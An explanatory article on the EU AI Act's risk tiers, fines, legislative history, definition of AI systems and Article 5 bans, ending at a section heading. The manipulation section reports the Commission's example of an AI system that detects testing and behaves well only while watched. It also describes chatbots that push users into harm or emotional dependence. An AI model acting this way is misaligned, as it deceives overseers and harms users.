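# The EU AI Act's bans and high-risk rules: what they cover, how they were negotiated, and whether they hold the technology back

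## What is the AI Act, and how does it sort AI by risk?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law on how companies and public bodies may make, sell and use artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses, puts heavy duties on a longer list that it calls high-risk, requires some openness about a few others, and leaves nearly everything else alone. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a regulation, so it binds people and firms in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times. An amendment of July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

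The EU wrote the AI Act partly because existing law left gaps where AI could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights, above all privacy and freedom from discrimination, as the legal scholar Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The EU also feared that national governments would fill those gaps separately, so that a company selling the same software in France and Germany would face two sets of rules. The Act therefore stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it expressly allows them. It allows stricter laws on identifying people at a distance by their faces, and laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

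### A product-safety law for software

Smuha calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", and most of its vocabulary makes sense only if it is read that way. The EU already had a standard way of regulating physical goods, the New Legislative Framework, which rests on two legal acts of 2008. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the AI Act as a module within that framework. For a toy, the framework works roughly as follows: lawmakers write safety requirements in general terms, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the toy against the requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. National inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, examine goods already on sale and can order unsafe ones to be withdrawn.

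A company that develops a program for sorting job applications, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or gives it away under its own name is the *provider*. An employer who uses the program to screen applicants is the *deployer*, which means any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A jobseeker who asks a chatbot to polish a cover letter is neither. These definitions, and the next two, come from the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that part of the Act.

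A system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider has in mind for it, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. This description largely determines which rules apply. For example, a text-ranking tool is high-risk if a firm markets it for screening job applicants, but not if a firm sells the same code for ordering a library catalogue.

*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body carries it out. The requirements are broad (a system must be accurate and robust, for example), and a *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that turns them into something an engineer can test. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the provider complies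 with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one such standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

This design puts duties on those who make and use AI and gives few rights to the people affected by it. The text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *EU AI Act* (2024), contains two main rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been broken may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its inspections. Under Article 86, a person may demand an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects them for the worse. The deployer must explain the part the AI played and the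 main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right to learn the reasons, but it would not get them the job or any money. For compensation, people have to use other laws that the Act leaves in place, such as those on data protection, discrimination or defective products.

Lawyers dispute whether product safety is the right tool for protecting rights. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the law combines two traditions, product safety and fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. Article 9, on risk management, illustrates the difficulty. It requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is "acceptable". That is sensible for a machine that might overheat, but it is harder to say what an acceptable residual risk of racial discrimination would be, or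 who other than the provider gets to judge it in the first instance.

### The tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The picture is useful but slightly misleading, because the Act sorts AI mainly by lists of uses. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but nobody calculates this for each new product to find its level.

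Article 5 bans the uses in the top risk tier, and the Commission counts nine of them. For example, an employer may not use software to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices. This ban also applies in schools, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Other banned uses include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them badly for it in unrelated settings) and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet.

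High-risk systems, the tier below banned ones, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. The standard example is software that sorts CVs; others are exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a safety check by an outside body. Others are high-risk because they appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it.

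The next level carries only transparency duties. People who talk to a customer-service chatbot, the usual example, have to know that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must also mark the output as artificial.

All other AI systems fall into the lowest risk tier, on which the Act imposes almost no duties. CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers*, a law firm's guide, gives spam filters and AI in video games as examples. The Act encourages their makers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Article 4, however, applies even to these systems. It originally required every provider and deployer to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. The 2026 amendment softened this to taking measures that support such understanding.

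The levels can overlap, and the same technology can fall into different levels depending on how it is used. The Act bans employers from using emotion-recognition software on their staff. If a shop uses the same software on its customers, the system is high-risk, and the shop must also tell the customers about it. Data-protection law must also permit the shop's use.

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is also easier to extend than the list of bans. The Commission can add uses within the areas the annex already covers, unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. Adding a ban takes a new law. EU lawmakers passed one in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

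The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which do not fit in the pyramid because they have no single intended purpose. These models, such as the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a small company builds a CV-sorting tool on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has the duties of a model provider, which mostly concern documentation and copyright, and the small company has those of a high-risk provider.

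### Fines and other sanctions

Article 99 sets upper limits for fines, and authorities decide the actual amount case by case. For a banned practice, the limit is 35 million euros or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties, it is 15 million euros or 3%. For giving authorities false or misleading information, it is 7.5 million euros or 1%. In each case the limit is the higher of the two figures, except for small and medium-sized firms, where it is the lower.

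That reversal makes the maximum fines much lower for small firms. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could pay up to 700 million for a banned practice and 300 million for breaking the high-risk rules. A start-up with a turnover of 2 million could pay at most 140,000 and 60,000. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text amending the Act, extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category, but not for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million euros therefore risks up to 3 million for breaking the high-risk rules and still up to 35 million for breaking a ban.

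Each member state decides to what extent authorities may fine its own public bodies, which are the likely deployers of many high-risk systems, such as those used in policing, welfare and border control.

A market surveillance authority that finds a system in breach can order the provider to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. For some companies, such an order may be a bigger worry than a fine. The authority can also demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still turns out to be dangerous. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls enforcement a hybrid because member states share it with the Commission. National authorities police most AI systems. The Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models and can fine their providers up to 15 million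 euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

### How the Act became law

Three institutions make EU laws of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each work out a position on it. Neither can pass the law without the other, so their negotiators meet behind closed doors, with the Commission assisting, until they agree on a single text in what is called a trilogue. Both institutions then vote on the text, their presidents sign it, and the EU publishes it in the Official Journal. The AI Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force 20 days later.

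When the Commission adopted an AI strategy in 2018, Smuha writes, the EU's major data-protection law had only just begun to apply and nobody envisaged another regulation. The Commission instead appointed a group of experts to draft ethics guidelines. It began to consider a binding law after the experts pointed to gaps in existing law, civil-society groups demanded mandatory rules, and some companies asked for legal certainty. The result was a White Paper, a document that sketches a possible law so that people can comment on it.

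Most of the dates below are from European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024). The vote count is from the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release, the Council's unanimity is from JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024), and the amendment's date is from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

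| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| February 2020 | The Commission publishes its White Paper on AI |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
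| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it unanimously |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, enters into force |

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The 2024 text has a chapter on them because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the proposal and the deal.

The votes on the Act were lopsided, but many people objected to it, and for opposite reasons. Many companies, some governments and a number of open-source developers complained that it reaches too far. They said it would load ordinary software with paperwork, hurt small firms most and leave Europe with less AI than its rivals. Rights groups complained that its exceptions leave people unprotected, particularly from the police, and that it trusts providers to check their own work. The reading list compiled by European Sources Online includes many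 examples of both complaints. Amnesty International said the 2021 proposal "falls short" on the day it was published, and two days after the 2023 deal the magazine *Social Europe* ran an article calling the Act "deregulation in disguise". A few months later the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned of "regulatory complexity for open-source AI". Smuha thinks both camps have valid concerns. The 2026 amendment gave something to each. In it, the European Parliament and Council conceded that the compliance burden had proved "heavier than expected" and postponed the high-risk duties, but they also added to the list of bans.

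## What counts as an AI system, and what is left out?

Apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act applies only to "AI systems". If a bank's credit-scoring program is an AI system, it is high-risk, and its provider must document it, manage its risks and answer to inspectors. If it is ordinary software, it has no obligations to meet under the Act, regardless of how many people it turns down. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider must first determine whether its software is an AI system, and some software that makes automated decisions is not. The definition attracted a lot of lobbying for that reason.

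### From a list of techniques to a general description

The 2021 proposal defined AI by the techniques used to build it. Its Article 3, reprinted in a table of governments' comments called *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered software that was developed with at least one technique from an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. That annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, listed machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. It also listed "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

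Read literally, that last item classified a shop's sales forecast as AI. *The EU wants to regulate statistics*, a blog post by Christofides, makes this complaint in its title. That was a fair reading of the definition, but the consequences were smaller than the title suggests. The proposal attached heavy duties only to listed uses, so the shop would have had almost nothing to do. The broad definition mattered where organizations use simple statistics to make decisions about people, especially in lending and insurance.

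The Council's position of December 2022 removed statistical methods from the list of techniques and kept the rest. Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped the list and moved towards the OECD's definition. The final Act follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023 very closely, and the European Parliament and Council did not change the Act's definition in the 2026 amendment.

The financial industry kept lobbying after the political deal of December 2023. In the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), seven associations argued that traditional credit scores follow predetermined rules, do not learn once in use, and are easy to explain and audit. They wanted a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles) to say that regression and decision trees could fall under the Act only when combined with machine learning. The final recitals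 do not mention regression, so the Commission had to address it in guidelines.

### What the final wording requires

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, it "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or content, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

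Most of these elements exclude very little, judging by the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025):

- *Autonomy* means some independence from human involvement. A program that waits for a person to type in data still has it, provided that it then produces the output by itself. Only fully manual systems fail.
- *Adaptiveness* means that the system goes on learning while in use. The word "may" makes this optional, so the banks' point that their models stay fixed after deployment does not take them outside the Act.
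- *Objectives* can be explicit, such as a quantity that the developer tells the program to minimise, or implicit in its training data or behaviour.
- *Outputs that influence an environment* include a robot arm's movements, but also changes to data flows or other software. A recommendation to hire someone counts even if a manager makes the final choice.

Nearly any useful program would pass these tests, so the definition depends mostly on the word "infers". Under the passage meant to explain it, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, a system must go beyond "basic data processing" by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. Machine learning qualifies, and so do logic- and knowledge-based approaches. But the recital also excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025),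 a law-firm analysis published by Data Protection Report, points out that this looks like a contradiction, because people write the rules of an expert system too.

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A spreadsheet, a credit score and a set of rules

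A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of invoices carries out a fixed instruction that a person wrote, and the Commission places standard spreadsheet software outside the definition of an AI system unless it has AI features built in. It also excludes dashboards that chart sales by region without recommending what to sell, and very simple predictors, such as one that takes last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

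Logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, is much harder. It multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the facts and the b's are the weights. Suppose b₀ is −3, the applicant's debts equal half a year's income (x₁ = 0.5) with a weight of 4, and the applicant has missed one payment (x₂ = 1) with a weight of 1. The total is 0 and the estimated probability of default is 50%. Without the missed payment, the total is −1 and the probability falls to about 27%. Anyone who has the weights can check this arithmetic. But the bank gets the weights by fitting the equation to past loans whose outcomes it knows, which matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, one of the machine-learning methods it counts as AI.

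Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission accepts that these systems can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Data Protection Report said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because many credit and insurance models would fall outside the high-risk rules.

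The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) rejects that reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argues that paragraph 42 covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, so a regression that helps decide who is eligible for welfare benefits would still be an AI system. The ICCL also calls the Commission's reasoning "bizarre", because how long people have used a method should not matter. Data Protection Report suggests that it might matter because the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks are not yet well understood. That is a weak reason in credit scoring, where an unfair refusal does the same damage whether the method is old or new.

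The ICCL has the better argument on the text. The Commission's examples in this part of the guidelines are weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, and none involves a decision about a person. But the Commission was clearly thinking about credit scoring. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over this use had delayed the guidelines. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, says in *Artificial Intelligence* that it helped move the Commission towards a narrower definition.

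Companies have since planned on the assumption that the definition excludes regression. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 financial firms, warned of signs that the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering that exclusion. The committee proposed judging the whole system instead of the method. A regression with stable, traceable variables would be ordinary software, but the same regression would count as AI at the end of a pipeline that retrains itself and generates its own variables. This distinction is workable, but it has little basis in Article 3(1), which makes adaptiveness optional. Two months later DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) still described the definition as a challenge for financial firms, which struggle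 to decide where one system ends and the next begins.

A welfare office might look for fraud using rules written by its officials. A recent change of address adds two points, irregular income adds three, and anyone who reaches five is investigated. Recital 12 seems to exclude this program, because no data went into the rules and the program only adds up points. If the office had obtained the points by fitting a regression to old fraud cases, the ICCL would count the program as AI. Yet both programs could use the same points and flag the same people. This is the best argument against a narrow definition, since losing benefits during a mistaken investigation harms a claimant just as much whether the points came from officials or from a regression.

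More elaborate rule systems may be covered. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they combine doctors' encoded knowledge to reach conclusions about a new patient. It does not explain how much combining is enough, and elsewhere in the same guidelines it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions using hand-written criteria, although it lists search among AI techniques. Data Protection Report's best guess is that basic rules are excluded and complex ones are covered, whoever wrote them. The German banks want classical expert systems excluded as well.

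*How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), another legal commentary, from Technology's Legal Edge, calls the result a "regulatory cliff" because software is either fully inside the definition or fully outside it. It favours a sliding scale on which more autonomous and adaptable systems face closer scrutiny. That would make the boundary less abrupt for industry, but the welfare office's points system would receive the least scrutiny.

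Counting as an AI system makes little difference for most software, because the Act imposes few duties on systems with no listed use. Data Protection Report therefore advises companies to check first whether a tool's use is banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties, and only then whether a high-risk or transparency case might fall outside the definition. It advises against relying on the definition to defend a banned practice, because the practice will probably cause trouble under other laws too.

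### Military, private and scientific uses

Some systems that are plainly AI fall outside the Act because of what people use them for. Article 2 contains these exclusions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page has the amended text.

The Act does not apply to AI that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether that organisation is an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor. If a company sells the same image-analysis program to an army and to a city's police force, the Act covers the police version, because ordinary policing is within its scope, though with exceptions of its own. The line between policing and national security is unclear, because Article 3 defines "law enforcement" but not "national security", and Article 2 leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. A government that wants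 to monitor a protest movement therefore has a reason to call it a security threat, and the Act gives outsiders few criteria for judging whether it is one.

The exclusion for private life matches the exception in the definition of a deployer, and it protects the user of a system but not the provider. Someone who uses an app at home to make fake nude pictures of a neighbour appears to fall outside the Act's new ban on such systems, so other laws would have to deal with that person.

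The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that researchers can lose this protection by publishing their work in the normal way.

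Their argument depends on two terms. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the maker's own use. "Placing on the market" means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service, and the protection of Article 2(8) ends when a system is placed on the market. If uploading a system to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face counts as placing it on the market, neither exclusion covers the upload. Major conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models, and putting a model behind a simple web demo can turn it into an AI system. A university group that released a CV-ranking demo with its paper might then have to meet the same risk management and documentation requirements as a software company. The open-source exemption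 would not help, because it does not cover high-risk systems.

The weak point is the term "commercial activity". Under EU guidance on product law, whether a supply is commercial depends on the circumstances of each case, such as how regularly someone supplies the product and with what intentions. The guidance excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists or charities. Wernick and Meding argue that the term must be broader in the AI Act because many high-risk uses are in the public sector, and a narrow reading would exempt public bodies. But a public body that builds a system for its own use is "putting it into service", and the definition of "putting into service" does not require commercial activity. A court could therefore read "commercial" narrowly and still apply the Act to a welfare agency that built its own system.

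Wernick and Meding also see ways for researchers to reduce the risk under the current text. Researchers could publish only a model's weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems, or state clearly that the intended purpose is scientific research. It is uncertain how far such disclaimers would protect them, but Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are an unlikely target for enforcement. They worry more that cautious university lawyers may advise against publishing. Research on banned uses, such as emotion recognition at work, is riskier still, because the bans can also apply to a researcher who only uses someone else's system.

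The 2026 amendment did not change either research exclusion. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked for guidance on how the exclusions work in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and product development. Wernick and Meding want the EU to state when academic publication triggers the Act's duties.

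## Which uses of AI are banned, and how did the list grow?

The 2021 proposal contained four bans: on subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people vulnerable because of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by the police, with exceptions. The 2024 Act had eight bans, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth, on certain AI-generated sexual material.

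The Council mostly widened the bans already in the proposal, while Parliament also asked for new ones. The final deal kept most of Parliament's additions but narrowed them.

| Use of AI | 2021 proposal | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques meant to distort behaviour, if physical or psychological harm is likely | Covers the effect as well as the intention | Adds manipulative and deceptive techniques; harm must be significant | As Parliament |
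| Exploiting vulnerability | Age or disability | Adds social or economic situation | Adds personality traits too | Age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | By or for public authorities | By anyone | By anyone | By anyone |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | No ban | No ban | Ban | Ban |
| Inferring emotions | No ban | No ban | At work, in education, by police and at borders | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
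| Sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | No ban | No ban | Any sensitive or protected trait | A short list of traits |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | No ban | No ban | If based on profiling or personality | If based solely on profiling or personality |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Police only, with exceptions | Police only, with exceptions | Everyone, no exceptions | Police only, with exceptions |

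The 2024 bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which explain each ban with examples but do not bind the courts. The guidelines were at first only a draft. Officials explained in a covering note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translators had finished every language version. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines were formally adopted on 29 July. Companies therefore had only draft guidance for nearly six months after the bans became binding.

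Each ban discussed here applies only if someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The bans therefore apply to both providers and deployers. They also cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The Commission expects the makers of these systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to forbid banned uses in their terms. The lists below give each ban's other conditions, all of which must hold.

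### Manipulation and exploitation

The current wording of Article 5 appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The ban on manipulation applies if:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
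- someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made; and
- that decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to cheat someone out of their savings meets all four conditions. In the Commission's view, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal cues to help people stop smoking does not, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. So the Act bans subliminal techniques only when a system meets all four conditions.

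The ban can apply even if nobody intends the harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The ban covers this chatbot if its provider has not taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that merely makes things up occasionally is usually outside the ban if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care and elections.

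One of the Commission's examples of deception, drawn from AI safety research, is a system that learns to recognise when someone is testing it, behaves well during the test and resumes its unwanted behaviour afterwards. The Commission thinks the Act may prohibit such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely. This fits the legal test awkwardly because the people deceived are the testers, so the harm would presumably have to follow from their decision to release the system or keep it running.

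The second ban protects people who are easier to exploit. It applies if:

- the system exploits a vulnerability that people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation;
- the aim or the effect is to distort their behaviour materially; and
- this causes them or someone else significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, covers an AI-powered toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. It can also cover advertising predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes. It does not cover advertising that targets people by their phone model or the size of their city, because these facts do not single out a vulnerable group. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, since anyone may be lonely, so a case about an app that exploits lonely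 adults would have to come under the first ban. A breach of the second ban is easier to prove in one respect, because proving it does not require showing that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The law assumes that people in the listed groups are already less able to protect themselves.

Advertisers have some reason to worry about both bans. Advertising is meant to change decisions, and plenty of it plays on people's biases. The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission lists factors to weigh, including severity, scale, duration and whether the harm is reversible, but it sets no threshold for financial loss, for example, and says each case must be judged individually. With fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, a cautious legal department may well reject a campaign that a court would have allowed.

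The Commission replies that persuasion is lawful if it is done openly and leaves people free to choose. A recital of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. This is partly circular, because the guidelines allow personalised advertising as long as it does not use manipulative techniques that subvert autonomy or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Still, the risk that the bans will catch ordinary advertising looks small, since very few advertisements lead anyone into significant harm and the Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

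It is larger for companion apps. Under the Commission's guidelines, an app that imitates human emotion to keep users engaged is lawful if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment, but the ban may apply if it makes users emotionally dependent, with risks such as suicidal behaviour. The same design could have either effect, and a developer could find out which only after releasing it. The guidelines reduce this problem by taking into account what the developer could reasonably have foreseen and what precautions it took, so evidence of careful testing would matter a great deal.

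Other critics think the bans cover too little. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the proposed manipulation bans would have little practical effect. The proposal required an intention to distort behaviour and harm to an individual, but harm often builds up without any single serious event. Lawmakers partly met this criticism by extending the bans to unintended distortion, to deceptive as well as subliminal techniques, and to financial as well as physical and psychological harm. But they also required the harm to be significant, which the proposal did not.

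That requirement matters for a system the Commission describes as manipulative, which secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. If the system costs a million customers five euros each, they lose five million euros in total, but each loses little. The guidelines count scale and cumulative effects in assessing harm, yet they also require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, the ban would probably not cover the system, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were right about the ban. EU consumer law might still protect these customers, because it forbids unfair commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

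### Social scoring

The phrase "social scoring" suggests a government that gives every citizen a single number. The ban is wider than that, and applies to companies too. Its conditions are that:

- the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time;
- it does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts; and
- the score leads to worse treatment that is in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

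The Commission's examples include a town that rates its residents' trustworthiness, marks them down for things like late library books and too little volunteering, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. By contrast, a car insurer may charge a customer more when a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

Several other examples resemble systems that European governments have used. In one, a tax authority looks for child-benefit fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands money back, driving families into debt. The Commission compares it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In another, an employment agency decides which unemployed people deserve help by scoring their marital status and chronic illnesses as well as their education. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.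 An insurer that sets life-insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank could also break the ban.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, argued in 2024 that the conditions and exceptions leave little of the ban on social scoring. The Commission's guidelines partly support this argument. Under them, scoring tends to be lawful when it serves a specific, legitimate purpose and complies with EU and national law, particularly when that law lists the data that may be used. A government that wants to score welfare claimants could therefore strengthen its case by passing a law that declares the data relevant. The Commission also accepts the use of data on how people behaved in refugee camps for decisions about resettling or employing them, although many people would consider these rather different contexts.

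But national law must comply with EU law, so a government cannot avoid the ban simply by passing a law. Providers and deployers must also show inspectors that their data is relevant and that the treatment is proportionate. Adding a human reviewer does not avoid the ban if the AI's score still plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. The definition of an AI system leaves the more serious gap. If a welfare office's hand-written points system is ordinary software rather than an AI system, Article 5 does not apply to it, even if its criteria are unrelated to fraud.

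### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

The ban on collecting face images applies if:

- an AI system creates or expands a facial recognition database;
- it does so by untargeted scraping, meaning that it gathers images indiscriminately instead of looking for particular people; and
- the images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

A company breaks this ban if it uses an automated program to collect every face it can find on social media, converts the faces into numerical form and lets customers search them. Posting a photograph of oneself publicly does not count as consent. The ban does not cover scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, because nobody can use such a model to recognise a real person. Nor does it cover a search for one suspect or for a defined group of trafficking victims. But the Commission considers a company that scrapes one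 group after another until it has everybody to be scraping indiscriminately.

The ban does not cover voice recordings, or databases that companies built before February 2025 and have not since expanded through untargeted scraping. Data-protection law still governs both. The Commission considers that untargeted scraping for face recognition already has no legal basis under that law. The AI Act mainly adds a way to act against those who sell the scraping tools, along with higher fines.

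The emotion ban applies if:

- the system identifies or infers emotions or intentions;
- it does so from biometric data, such as facial expressions, gestures or the sound of a voice;
- the person is at work or in an educational institution; and
- the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

An employer may not use a camera system to infer from a worker's frown that she is angry with customers. The ban also covers recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, a trade-press report on the guidelines. A system that warns a pilot or lorry driver who is getting tired is lawful, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, so software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails alone seems to fall outside it.

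The distinction between an expression and an emotion has some odd results. Under the guidelines, a broadcaster may use AI to count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but not to infer that they are happy. The law may therefore do little for a presenter who is told off for not smiling enough.

The Act gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The first is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. This second reason explains why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, but it would apply at least as well to someone questioned by border guards. Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in border control and policing too, but the final Act treats those uses as high-risk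 instead.

The last of the 2024 bans outside policing concerns biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to groups on the basis of their bodies or the way they move or speak. It applies if:

- the system categorises people individually;
- it relies on their biometric data; and
- it does this to deduce their race, their religion or philosophy of life, their politics, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sex life or sexual orientation.

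Software that guessed from visitors' faces which of them were gay would meet these conditions. Article 5 exempts some categorisation by the police. It also lets developers label a lawfully acquired set of face photographs by race, for instance to check that a training set is not almost entirely white. The definition in Article 3 excludes systems that are only an accessory to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The list of traits does not include age, sex or hair colour. The ban also does not stop a company from inferring someone's politics from their shopping, because a shopping history is not biometric data, though data-protection law may prohibit this.

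### Sexual images without consent

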